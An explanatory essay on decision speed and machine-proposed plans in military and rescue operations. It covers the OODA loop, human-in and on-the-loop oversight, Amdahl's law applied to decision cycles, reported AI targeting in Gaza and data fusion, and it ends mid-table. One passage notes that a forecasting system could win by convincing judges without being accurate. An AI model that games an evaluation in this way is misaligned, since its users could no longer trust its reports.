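# Decision Speed and Machine-Proposed Courses of Action for Unmanned Systems in Cyber and Multi-Domain Operations

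## Military decisions, courses of action and autonomy

A military decision is a commander's choice about how to use people, vehicles and information to reach a goal. Staff officers do most of the work behind it: they gather reports, work out what is possible and write the orders. Armed forces now use software for parts of this work. Some programs sort incoming reports or propose plans, and others steer vehicles or block traffic on a computer network without waiting for human approval. The usual reason is speed, which is useful only if the plans are also sound.

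### A search at sea

At 02:00 on a winter night, five people aboard a fishing boat send a broken distress call and then fall silent. A naval headquarters has two long-range drones with heat-sensing cameras, a crewless rescue boat and a small underwater vehicle with sonar. These are all *unmanned systems*, meaning air, ground, surface or underwater vehicles with no crew aboard, together with their control software. A satellite monitors for emergency beacons. A network-defence team, which caught an intruder in the port's systems a week earlier, guards the radio links and the computers connected to them. A *multi-domain operation* coordinates actions across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and this search already involves all of these except land.

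The duty doctor thinks anyone in the water could live until about 08:00. That gives a *time budget* of six hours, the time between the first usable warning and the last moment at which action still helps. The rescue boat needs two and a half hours to reach the area, and the search will take perhaps two more, which leaves ninety minutes for everything before departure. The *decision cycle* is the sequence from observing something to acting on it, including communication and approval, which people tend to forget. A program that drafts a plan in ten seconds saves little time if the one officer who can approve it takes forty minutes to reach by telephone.

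*Data fusion* combines reports from different sources into one estimate of what is present and what it is doing. In a search for a boat in distress, for example, the boat's beacon might give a position eight kilometres north of the one in the distress call, coastal radar might have lost a contact somewhere between the two, and a drone camera might show a warm spot that could be a life raft or a seal. Fusing these reports produces a map of where a raft has probably drifted, with the uncertain areas marked.

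The staff uses the map to draw up *courses of action*. A course of action is a candidate plan that specifies which forces do what, where, when and in what order to reach a stated goal. In one candidate, both drones fly along the drift line while the boat heads for the last reported position. In another, one drone stays high as a radio relay because the boat will pass beyond the range of the shore station. This makes the search slower. "Send everything north" is not a course of action because it has no times and no order of events. If a program proposes ten courses of action and experienced rescue coordinators find seven of them workable and tactically sound, its *validity* is 70 per cent. Validity does not measure whether the best available plan was among the ten.

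### From mission to order

The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual from 1997, divides the military decision-making process into seven steps: receipt of the mission, mission analysis, development of courses of action, analysis of them, comparison, approval, and production of orders. Staffs issue warning orders during the process so that the units below can start preparing before the plan is complete. According to the U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on large-scale combat operations, this is still the primary planning process for the staff of a division, a formation of ten thousand soldiers or more. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, reports that staffs do better at the Army's training centres when they have rehearsed the process beforehand.

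In *Planning*, Pitts (2025), a retired colonel who observed and coached units on exercise, says mission analysis should find the hardest part of the task and the conditions that make it hard. For a river crossing, a good staff asks where the river is narrow enough and the banks firm enough for a bridge, instead of just copying "conduct river crossing" onto its list of tasks. The rescue staff might write, "Given a drifting raft and a boat beyond radio range of the shore, how do we keep contact long enough to pick anyone up?" Framing the problem this way already points towards the relay drone.

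Courses of action have to be feasible, acceptable, suitable and complete. If there are several, they also have to be distinguishable. This matters a good deal when software writes them, because it can easily produce ten plans that differ by only a few hundred metres.

The staff next tests the plan in what the Army calls the wargame, stepping through it in order and asking what each unit does and needs at each moment. The main product is a synchronization matrix, a table that lists the actions, their places and sequence, and the conditions that must hold before each one starts. Pitts writes that in practice the wargame tends to happen late at night, and tired officers begin to answer "no change" at every turn. In one result he describes, a headquarters loses contact with its own companies as they near the objective because nobody planned to move the command post or a relay station forward.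 A rescue staff that skipped the wargame would lose contact with its boat for the same reason.

The remaining options are then compared, the commander picks or amends one, and the order sets out what each unit and vehicle must do.

Pitts cites the Army's current planning manual, which proposes 30 per cent of the available time for mission analysis and 20 per cent for developing courses of action. He also complains that slow staffs deny the units below them their two-thirds of the time. If the naval headquarters followed those rules, it would keep thirty of its ninety minutes and spend nine of those on mission analysis and six on developing courses of action. This shortage of time makes software that drafts options attractive.

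Bad plans are not always caused by a lack of time, however. Pitts watched a battalion whose staff had written its order for an airfield operation weeks ahead. The order covered the parachute landing in detail, but after that it gave only a route to the airfield and a circle drawn around it. At the airfield, the commander could not control the force or estimate how much of the field it had cleared. Afterwards, Pitts gave the same people fifteen minutes to draw the plan they wished they had used, starting with the commander's guidance, and they produced a much better one. Hindsight must have helped, but a faster planning tool would not have helped a staff that had weeks to plan and no clear guidance.

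### Boyd's loop

The other standard description of military decisions is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which comes from John Boyd, a U.S. Air Force colonel and theorist. In the search, the drone's camera and the beacon supply observations. Orienting means making sense of them, deciding means picking a place to look, and acting means looking there, which produces new observations.

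Boyd was slow to define the OODA loop. *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025), an essay on Slightly East of New, a site devoted to Boyd's ideas, counts 319 slides from before his final briefing. The phrase "OODA loop" stands by itself on only five of them, and none of the five defines it. Elsewhere it nearly always follows "inside", as in operating inside an opponent's loop. *The OODA Loop and Lean*, on the same site, describes a 1989 briefing to the aircraft maker Lockheed that showed the idea as four words in a circle, much like the plan-do-check-act cycle that factories use for quality control. Boyd's own sketch, from 28 June 1995, looks quite different.

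In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd's finished diagram of the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop labels the decision a hypothesis and the action a test. Orientation sits in the middle and includes cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experience, new information, and the work of taking ideas apart and recombining them. Arrows marked "implicit guidance and control" run from orientation directly to observation and action. These arrows can represent a practised drone operator who sees a flicker of heat and swings the camera towards it before anybody has decided anything, which a simple ring of the four steps cannot show.

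The staff sequence is a procedure with paperwork at each step, and a staff may run it once before the boat leaves harbour. The loop, by contrast, describes what every operator and headquarters involved does continuously, before the order and long after it. The diagram alone does not show whether the side with the quicker loop wins.

### Informing, recommending and acting

Suppose the headquarters buys one software package for its searches. At 02:20 the package informs staff by drawing the drift map. At 02:30 it recommends the relay plan by ranking it above the others. At 05:10 it acts, when a drone running the same package turns towards a heat source that no person has looked at. Sales literature may describe all three as AI for decision-making, but they differ in what a person must do before the vehicle turns. Someone must still think of a plan after seeing the map and approve the plan after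 seeing the ranking, while the drone turns without anyone doing anything.

A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data or recommends an action which a person may accept or reject, so the term covers the map and the ranking. *Autonomy* is a system's ability to choose among actions within set limits without a human choosing each one, and only the drone has it.

Official usage is looser. The Defense Science Board, which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, treats autonomy in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) as a decision delegated within boundaries. It calls a system automated if it follows fixed rules without deviation, and autonomous if it composes and selects courses of action from its own knowledge of the situation. The two usages agree up to this point, but the board also includes software with no body, such as planning and expert advisory programs, which it calls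 "autonomy at rest" to distinguish it from the "autonomy in motion" of robots and vehicles. A planner that only makes suggestions is autonomous in this sense. Anyone who compares claims about autonomous systems has to check which sense each writer means, because a wrong suggestion causes harm in a different way from a wrong action.

Alberts (2017), in *Agility, Automation, and Autonomy*, starts by asking who holds the right to decide. Automation and autonomy both give decision rights to something other than a person, and Alberts wants armed forces to make that transfer explicitly because its consequences are poorly understood. Alberts thinks cyber defences need both. In the search, the network team might let its software cut off a hijacked account before anyone investigates.

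Once a machine can act, a person can oversee it in two ways. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person approves, so the rescue boat proposes a new heading and waits. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so the boat turns as the duty officer monitors it. The two arrangements differ most when the radio fails. The boat with a human in the loop carries on with its old orders or stops, even if the raft is in sight. The boat with a human on the loop continues to choose its own actions, and the duty officer can neither see nor stop them until contact returns.

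Neither label guarantees the human control it implies. An officer who approves forty requests an hour without reading them is only formally in the loop. Alberts makes a similar but broader observation, based on case studies and anecdote, that commanders usually believe their chosen way of exercising command is working as designed, even when their organisation has drifted into a different one.

Anyone who delegates a decision to a machine also has to set *delegation limits*, the conditions of place, time, target, action and confidence under which the machine may act without approval. For example, the drone might be allowed to descend towards heat sources of human size and photograph them until 08:00, provided it stays inside the search box and the software estimates at least a one in five chance that the source is a person. In *A Path to Understanding Autonomy in Defense Technology*, an opinion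 column in The Cipher Brief, Joey Gagnard argues that a commander can delegate control to a machine in this way while keeping command, and with it responsibility for whatever follows. Keeping the commander responsible for the drone does not ensure that the limits are well chosen.

### The Defense Science Board's 2016 study

In November 2014, the Pentagon's head of acquisition asked the Defense Science Board what was preventing wider use of autonomy, and the board published its study in June 2016. The study's co-chairs, Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, named six operational challenges that autonomy could ease: rapid decision-making, high-volume or highly varied data, intermittent communications, complex coordination, dangerous missions, and missions requiring persistence and endurance. The winter search involves all six. The board wanted the Department of Defense to move faster and proposed ten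 demonstration projects, including automated cyber response.

The board's evidence on speed came mostly from business. Card companies were screening more than 1,200 transactions a second and spotting fraud within ten milliseconds, and IBM's Watson for Oncology offered doctors a recommended treatment within thirty seconds. These figures show that machines can answer quickly, but they have little bearing on whether a staff would get a better plan. The board itself explained why commercial success might not carry over. A company can arrange its warehouse to suit the robot and leave the hard cases to people, and it rarely faces an opponent trying to make the system fail. Years later, Air Force trials measured machine-written military plans against human ones. The board's forecasts are also dated, since it listed natural language processing as a likely near-term capability and that is now in everyday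 use.

The chapter on trust has held up better. The board distinguished trustworthiness, which engineers have to build into a system, from the trust that commanders, testers, lawmakers and the public place in it. It expected misuse when the two did not match, through either over-trust or under-trust. Over-trust, or *automation bias*, means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when the duty officer sends the only boat to a seal because the screen showed it as a raft. Under-trust, or *algorithm aversion*, means rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when the officer then ignores the next sighting, which is the raft. The board thought that without well-founded trust, forces would adopt autonomous systems only for missions they could not perform otherwise.

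Several barriers stood in the way. A machine may have different sensors from the people it works with and reach its answer in a way no person would. It may not detect that conditions have departed from those its designers assumed, for example because ice is forming on a wing or someone is feeding it false satellite positions. People may be unable to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, redirect it, or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. Machine and crew may also pursue different goals, as in the airliner accidents of the 1990s cited by the board, in which the pilots were trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was commanding a climb. Clumsy interfaces slow the work down, and a system that keeps learning after testing becomes somewhat different from the version that passed.

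One remedy is *transparency*, the extent to which a system shows the reasons for its advice and the results it predicts. The search software could show that it recommends the relay plan because the boat will lose radio contact at forty kilometres, and how much the relay will reduce search time. An officer can check that reason against a chart. The board wanted such explanations for command in particular, because planning air operations often took several days and proceeded in stages. Machines could revise such a plan far faster than a staff could absorb the changes.

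An explanation does not help someone whose attention is elsewhere. The board said it is well documented that people who are busy with another task fail when they must suddenly take over from an automatic system in difficulty. This is a reason not to treat a human on the loop as a complete safeguard.

The board also hoped that demonstrations would build trust through familiarity, but operators can grow comfortable with a system that has only been lucky. The study's better protection is red teaming, in which an independent group attacks the system as an adversary would, at every stage from first concept to use in the field. The board noted that most potential military uses of autonomy are not lethal. Both the public debate about autonomous weapons and the rules that govern them therefore concern a smaller group of systems.

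The study's largest-scale example of machine-proposed courses of action, under the heading "Generating future loop options", was an imagined system that would read news, social media and intelligence from around the world, work out what was causing an emerging social movement, project several ways events might go, and assess what the United States could do about each. One earlier research effort had given seven days' warning of civil protests, and three weeks' warning of disease outbreaks compared with World Health Organization assessments. But such forerunners relied on correlations. In the board's analogy, they could forecast a storm but could not explain it or show what would change its path. Choosing a course of action requires an explanation because planners need to know what would happen if they intervened, and people, unlike weather, respond to what is done about them. Correlation-based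 forecasting also needs many past examples, which rare events such as coups do not provide.

The board proposed a prize competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at about $75 million over four years. Entrants would first train their systems on history that left out one episode, such as the fighting in Ukraine, and then try to predict that episode. A system would pass if its list of likely outcomes included the real one, so a program that listed nearly everything could do well. In the later rounds, on events still unfolding, judges would reward persuasive accounts of cause and complete lists of possible futures, giving extra weight to futures supported by strong evidence. Nobody would yet know which account was right, so a system could win by convincing its users without showing that its account was accurate.

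## How fast a decision needs to be

A staff sets a time budget by working backwards from the last moment when action would still help. That moment usually depends on outside conditions, such as how long people survive in cold water or how fast a missile flies. The staff then subtracts the time its vehicles need to do the job, and the whole decision cycle has to fit into what remains. The naval headquarters used this method to arrive at ninety minutes for everything before the rescue boat's departure. The surest way to check whether the cycle fits is to record the time at each handover during an exercise.

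### Where the minutes go

Suppose the headquarters does this and finds its cycle takes sixty minutes. It then buys software that cuts the time it takes to draft options from twenty minutes to two.

| Stage | What happens | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A drone passes over the last reported position | 8 | 8 |
| Transmission | Its images arrive over a slow link | 4 | 4 |
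| Understanding | Staff compare beacon, radar and camera | 10 | 10 |
| Generating options | Staff or software draft the plans | 20 | 2 |
| Approval | Someone finds and briefs the officer in charge | 12 | 12 |
| Execution | The order goes out and the boat casts off | 6 | 6 |
| Total | | 60 | 42 |

The software shortens one stage by 90 per cent and the cycle by only 30 per cent. The general formula is:

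speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here *f* is the fraction of the cycle that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. With *f* = 20/60 and *s* = 10, the speed-up is 1/(0.667 + 0.033), or 1.43. This is Amdahl's law. Even if software drafted options instantly, the speed-up would be only 1.5, because the other forty minutes of work would remain. If the log shows that ten of the twelve approval minutes were spent finding the right officer, the headquarters could save those ten minutes by seating that officer in the room.

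The speed-up also depends on where the cycle ends. If the cycle includes the two and a half hours at sea and the two hours of searching, the rescue takes 330 minutes, and the software reduces that to 312, a speed-up of 1.06. A boat that was 20 per cent faster would save 25 minutes, compared with the software's 18. A supplier who advertises planning "ten times faster" may be quoting *s* alone, and the buyer has to work out *f*.

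The formula assumes that the stages follow one another and that speeding up one stage creates no work in another. But ten plans take longer to read and check than three. If the checking adds more than eighteen minutes, the headquarters is slower with the software than without it.

### Typical budgets

The time a defender has to respond to anything flying towards them is roughly the distance from where it is detected to the last point at which a defence still works, divided by its speed. For example, a small drone might fly at 30 metres a second. If a sensor detects it at two kilometres and a jammer must act before it comes within 500 metres, the crew has 50 seconds. If a hill hides the drone until it is 800 metres away, the crew has 10 seconds.

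ARI, a US advocacy group on AI policy, discusses a rule that would guarantee operators at least five seconds for a decision, half of the shorter time budget for drones. ARI points out that operators must take in what is on the screen before they can understand it or predict where it is heading, and each of these steps takes time. ARI also concedes that a delay could give an advantage to an opponent without one, though slow data links already cause delays.

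*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) states that a nuclear missile typically takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact. Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound, or roughly 1.6 kilometres a second. At that speed, a weapon first detected 400 kilometres away arrives in about four minutes. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021) describes cycle times approaching zero but gives no figures. Cowen and Williams prefer a human in the loop, which they call "management by consent", and would move to a human on the loop only when almost no time is left.

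In cyber defence, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, for the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that uses it. The tracker shows this average falling below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below both a week and a day in 2026. The average indicates how long defenders have to patch a flaw, although the first attack may hit somebody else's network. It is little guide to how long a defender has once an intruder is inside.

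Staff planning takes much longer. The Defense Science Board said air operations planning often takes several days. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites reports that the U.S. military's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data to identify targets, got information to senior commanders in minutes during the 2026 war with Iran, instead of the hours or days it used to take.

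| Decision | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warning | Launch | Impact | Under 30 minutes | Amoroso and colleagues |
| Hypersonic missile defence | Detection at 400 km | Impact | About 4 minutes | Worked example |
| Drone defence | Detection at 2 km | Drone 500 m away | 50 seconds | Worked example |
| Patching a software flaw | Disclosure | First observed attack | Under a day on average in 2026 | The Cipher Brief |
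| Planning air operations | Planning begins | Plan complete | Often several days | Defense Science Board |

The last row records how long staffs took, while the rows above it record how long events allow. A staff that spends three days on a plan may have had a week, or may have needed the plan sooner. Claims that AI has cut a process from days to minutes usually omit how much time was available, so they cannot show whether the old process was too slow.

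### Does the faster side win?

The case for speed usually begins with Boyd's loop. The U.S. doctrine that grew from it holds that success often depends on completing the loop faster and more accurately than the adversary, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a paper on language models in military decisions. The reasoning is that each side responds to the other, so whoever acts first changes the situation while the opponent is still planning for the old one.

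This holds when one action can forestall another, as when an interceptor has to reach a missile before the missile lands. It is less convincing over a longer operation, because speed, or how quickly a force completes one action, differs from tempo, the rate at which it can keep producing useful actions relative to its opponent. Tempo depends on fuel, repairs, rest and whether one action prepares the next. For example, a search drone that turns towards every new warm spot within a second reacts very fast but may cover very little of the sea.

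Advocates then argue that people now limit the speed of decisions. According to a piece in The Cipher Brief, AI can cut the time spent observing and orienting to nearly nothing, but the cycle still runs at human speed as long as a person makes the decision. That follows from the formula if the machine's picture of the situation needs no checking. The same piece argues that a reviewer who redoes the machine's work loses most of the time saved, while one who doesn't adds delay without adding much safety.

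Gagnard's next premise is that an opponent may remove people from its decisions altogether and act orders of magnitude faster. This is possible, and the patching figures make it plausible in cyber defence, but Gagnard offers no measurement of any opponent's decision cycle in other kinds of operation. Gagnard would judge each case by whether the action is reversible and how far its effects can spread, rather than leave every decision to machines. Patching an isolated computer would therefore be treated differently from a lethal strike. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, agrees with Gagnard that a commander can delegate to a machine and keep command.

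Even if all three premises hold, speed helps only when the action is right. In 1988 the U.S. cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues note that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. The crew might have made a better decision if they had waited, and they could not reverse the one they made.

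Waiting can also bring information, and a staff can sometimes estimate how much time that information would save. Suppose the rescue staff has two possible positions for the raft and thinks the northern one 60 per cent likely. Going to the wrong place adds eighty minutes. If the boat heads north at once, the expected delay is 0.4 × 80, or 32 minutes. A drone could check first, which would take twenty minutes and raise the chance of choosing correctly to 95 per cent. The expected delay would then be 20 + (0.05 × 80), or 24 minutes, eight fewer than if the boat left at once. Waiting is better only if the drone takes less than twenty-eight minutes. The boat could also head for a point between the two positions while the drone checks, but not if the software offers only "go" and "wait".

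Armed forces already slow down on purpose to lower the risk to civilians, which Wavell Room, a British site for military writing, calls "tactical patience". An article in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine should require systems to show competing hypotheses and uncertainty even if this slows decisions, because a commander who sees only the machine's first choice has lost part of the decision without noticing. Bo and Dorsey (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, put the "need" for speed in quotation marks and ask how it harms civilians. The case for speed seems strongest where the first action settles the matter and a mistake is easy to reverse. Cutting a suspicious laptop off from a network often meets both conditions, while a strike on a building meets only the first.

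### When events impose the haste

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure inherent in a situation from time pressure created by an organisation. Their example of inherent pressure is nuclear early warning, because a defender cannot lengthen a missile's flight. Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to process sensor data faster and leave leaders more of the thirty minutes to think.

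The three authors doubt that it would. Nobody can tell from a system's average accuracy whether a particular alarm is real. Machine vision also makes mistakes that a person would not, and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Somebody would therefore have to check each warning, which could take as long as the time gained, or longer.

Nobody could skip the check, because even an excellent detector would raise false alarms. Suppose one examines its data once a minute and wrongly reports a launch once in a million examinations. It would raise a false alarm about every two years. Nuclear attacks are so much rarer than this that any given alarm would almost certainly be false.

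The three authors give no timings for the checks, so we can only guess how much time would be lost. Staff could do some of the checking while leaders assemble, for instance. A sensor that detected preparations before launch would also help, because the decision process could start earlier. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) goes further than the three authors and recommends keeping AI decision-support systems out of nuclear command and control entirely.

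### When a force creates its own haste: Gaza

Amoroso and colleagues' example of induced pressure is Israel's alleged use of AI in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The reporting centres on two systems, the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender learned the traits of known militants, such as their communication patterns, and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people.

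The pace of strikes was very high. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. B., a senior officer who spoke to +972, said that superiors shouted for more targets and that the army attacked targets with lower ratings on days when the list ran short. Amoroso and colleagues cite an earlier +972 investigation in which a source felt that superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated. If these accounts are accurate, the reviewers were short of time because their own organisation wanted more targets.

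Defenders of the pace reply that the war required it. Ynet's *'Man replaced by machine'*, an account of a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, quotes Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, who argues that the faster Israel finds and removes enemy capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. That argument depends on striking the right targets. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, notes that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October, so the main threat to its forces was rocket fire, and doubts that all the places struck that week were active launch sites.

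The harm from an extra hour's delay depends on the decision. A rocket crew may be gone in ten minutes, but whether a particular man belongs to Hamas does not change in an hour, and an analyst can look into it days before anyone knows where he will sleep. According to +972, a separate program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted the army when a marked man came home. That alert opened a short window for a strike but did not shorten the time available to establish who he was.

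### How long did the reviewers have?

The best-known figure for decision time is the twenty seconds that B. told +972 he spent on each target, dozens of times a day. He said he checked only that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. Permission to bomb then depended on a separate examination of collateral damage. The magazine's sources said the army adopted Lavender's lists wholesale about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correctly linked to Hamas.

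The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. In its published reply to The Guardian, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures call for an individual assessment of military advantage and expected collateral damage. The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with footage +972 obtained of a 2023 lecture, in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. The rest of the reply describes what the rules require and, as Elliott observes, the IDF does not explicitly deny the twenty-second figure.

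Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post investigation, say in a footnote that the reports of reviews lasting only seconds are "likely incorrect". They interpret Lavender's use as reflecting the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. Ynet's account of the same investigation doesn't settle whether the reports are correct, because it gives no time per target. According to Ynet, before the war analysts needed two independent sources for each target, which a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated. Ynet also says that analysts review the Gospel's recommendations before senior officers approve them.

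Elliott tries to test the claims with public numbers. The Israeli Air Force announced that it struck 3,600 targets in its first hundred hours, or thirty-six an hour. Elliott guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time and finds careful review at that pace implausible. At that rate, ten lawyers would have had almost seventeen minutes per target, which is hurried but fifty times longer than twenty seconds. Those hundred hours also ended more than a week before the date +972 gives for the wholesale adoption of Lavender's lists. The strike rate shows great haste at the start of the war but cannot confirm what B. said about a later stage.

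In a reply beneath Elliott's article, Cox, a former military lawyer, argues that no rule requires a lawyer to review every target, that intelligence and operations staff ought to work closely together, and that Elliott should be more cautious about unnamed sources. Elliott thinks the army is describing how the tools should work, while the officers are describing how people used them under pressure. That seems the most likely explanation, though it rests on a few anonymous witnesses. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, finds that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy, but that nobody can fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems.

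The number of seconds may matter less than what the reviewer checked. Checking only whether a voice is male catches women marked by mistake but misses every man marked by mistake, however long it takes. If the 10 per cent error rate held across a list of 37,000, about 3,700 people on it had no such link to Hamas. Reviewers might not have found them even with more time at the same screen. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military uses rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, so reviewers would have needed other evidence as well as more time.

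### The duty to take precautions

The law sets no minimum review time. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Israel has not ratified the protocol, but *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) describes the duty to verify as codifying pre-existing law.

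Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes that attackers must use the best means reasonably available and seek more information when in doubt, though the duty does not require certainty or the most advanced sensors. An attack on mere suspicion violates the law. If time passes between the decision and the attack, attackers must update what they know. For targets that appear suddenly, staff may use a faster analysis with criteria set in advance, provided it still allows real precautions. Quéguiner cites a Human Rights Watch report on Iraq in 2003, where collateral damage estimates usually worked well for planned targets but much less well for sudden ones.

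A decision-support system does not take over this duty. The ICRC's submission states that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and warns that a person who acts on the machine's output alone becomes a "human rubber stamp". It also acknowledges that such systems can help, for example by bringing together information about where civilians are.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice in Gaza breached the duty to take precautions, but this depends on disputed accounts. If the accounts are accurate, the army could not easily argue that more checking wasn't feasible, because it could have asked for fewer targets or assigned more analysts. Checking each of the 37,000 names for half an hour would have taken 18,500 working hours, or about twenty-three eight-hour days for a hundred people. An army at war might reasonably say it could not spare them, but it would then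 have to show what it would have lost by striking fewer people on the list.

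## Combining mixed data into one picture

More time helps a reviewer only if the information on the screen is current and comes from more than one source. That depends largely on data fusion. Fusion can also hide old or repeated information, because it replaces several conflicting reports with one symbol on the map.

### From separate reports to one estimate

The rescue staff wants a picture of the sea at 02:20, so the fusion software first adjusts every reported position to that time and puts it on the same map. Coastal radar lost its contact at 01:50, and anything drifting north at two kilometres an hour has since moved another kilometre. Format mistakes can cause larger errors than drift. If a clerk types 54 degrees 30 minutes as 54.30 degrees, the raft appears 22 kilometres too far south, because 30 minutes is half a degree.

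The software then has to decide which reports concern the same object, a step engineers call association. It compares the gap between two reports with the typical error in that gap. Suppose the radar contact, after the correction for drift, lies four kilometres north of the position in the distress call, with a typical error of one kilometre. The beacon lies eight kilometres north, with a typical error of two. The gap between them is four kilometres, which is 1.8 times its typical error of √(1² + 2²), or 2.2 kilometres. Two reports of one raft would differ by at least this much about 7 per cent of the time. Many systems accept a match at up to two or three times the typical error, so they would treat both reports as the same raft unless another boat nearby fitted better.

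To estimate the position, the software averages the two reports and gives more weight to the more precise one. The usual weight is one divided by the square of the typical error, so the radar counts for 1 and the beacon for ¼:

position = (1 × 4 + ¼ × 8) / (1 + ¼) = 4.8 km north

typical error = √(1 / (1 + ¼)) = 0.9 km

The combined error is smaller than that of either report, which is the main reason to fuse them. But the formula gives an error of 0.9 kilometres no matter how far apart the reported positions are. If the radar contact was a cargo ship, the map would show the raft in the wrong place, and that position would look more precise than one based on the beacon alone.

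The software gives each possible identity a probability, for example 50 per cent raft, 30 per cent seal and 20 per cent debris. An officer who sees only the word "raft" on the map cannot tell that the software gave it a 50 per cent chance.

Estimates also get worse with age. If the drift speed is uncertain by half a kilometre an hour, four hours add two kilometres of error. The total error becomes √(0.9² + 2²), or 2.2 kilometres, which makes the search area about six times larger. Records of buildings and harbours also go out of date, because people change how they use them. Suppose the staff keeps a list of small harbours where a boat could land survivors, and 2 per cent of them close each year. An entry that was correct ten years ago has an 82 per cent chance of being correct now, so a list of 1,000 such entries would contain about 180 wrong ones.

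Each item in the picture needs a record of who or what observed it, when, and which earlier items went into it. The date has to be the date of the observation, not the date a file was saved or opened, because a file saved yesterday may contain a photograph from ten years ago.

### Images, tracks, text and logs

Images arrive faster than people can look at them. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its pictures, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Software can get through them all, but it makes mistakes. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, the U.S. military's Maven software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In conditions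 such as bad weather, the software's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer versions are probably better, since CSIS reports a dramatic improvement in the system's performance, but it gives no new accuracy figures.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study of how the U.S. Army developed Maven, describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen, which is sensible but depends on somebody noticing the decline. Even a sharp picture shows a building's walls and roof better than what happens inside.

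Radar gives position and speed many times a minute but little information about identity. Waves can hide a raft completely. When two boats pass close together, the software may swap their tracks and assign each boat the other's history. If two radars are aligned to slightly different norths, one boat can appear as two.

People can report things that no sensor detects, such as how many were aboard and whether they had life jackets, but their reports are harder to match to an exact place and time. "Ten miles off the point" doesn't specify which point or which kind of mile, and the time at the top of a message may be when someone typed it, an hour after the event. Language models can quickly extract names and places from such text, but fitting the results into a database is difficult. For example, a field that accepts only "military" or "civilian" cannot record "appears to have changed".

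Network logs have the opposite problem. They record events precisely but don't reliably identify the people behind them. A log can show that an account connected at 02:11:07 from a certain address, but not who was typing. If one server's clock runs ninety seconds slow, the records may show data leaving before the intruder arrived. A single login can also leave entries in three systems, and a program that doesn't link them will count three suspicious events. An empty log proves little, since intruders can delete entries. An opponent can also forge any of these kinds of data.

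### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the camera software flags nine in ten rafts, and also flags one in ten of the other warm spots it examines, mostly seals. A flag is then nine times likelier if the spot is a raft than if it is not. Past searches suggest that 10 per cent of warm spots are rafts. Bayes' rule combines these two facts:

odds after the report = odds before the report × how many times likelier the report is if the claim is true

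A probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by nine gives 9 to 9, or 50 per cent. Counting gives the same result. Out of 100 warm spots, ten are rafts, and the software flags nine of them. It also flags nine of the other ninety, so half of its eighteen flags are right.

| Evidence | Odds that it is a raft | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One flag | 1 to 1 | 50% |
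| One flag and a second, independent report of the same strength | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| One flag and a copy of it | 1 to 1 | 50% |

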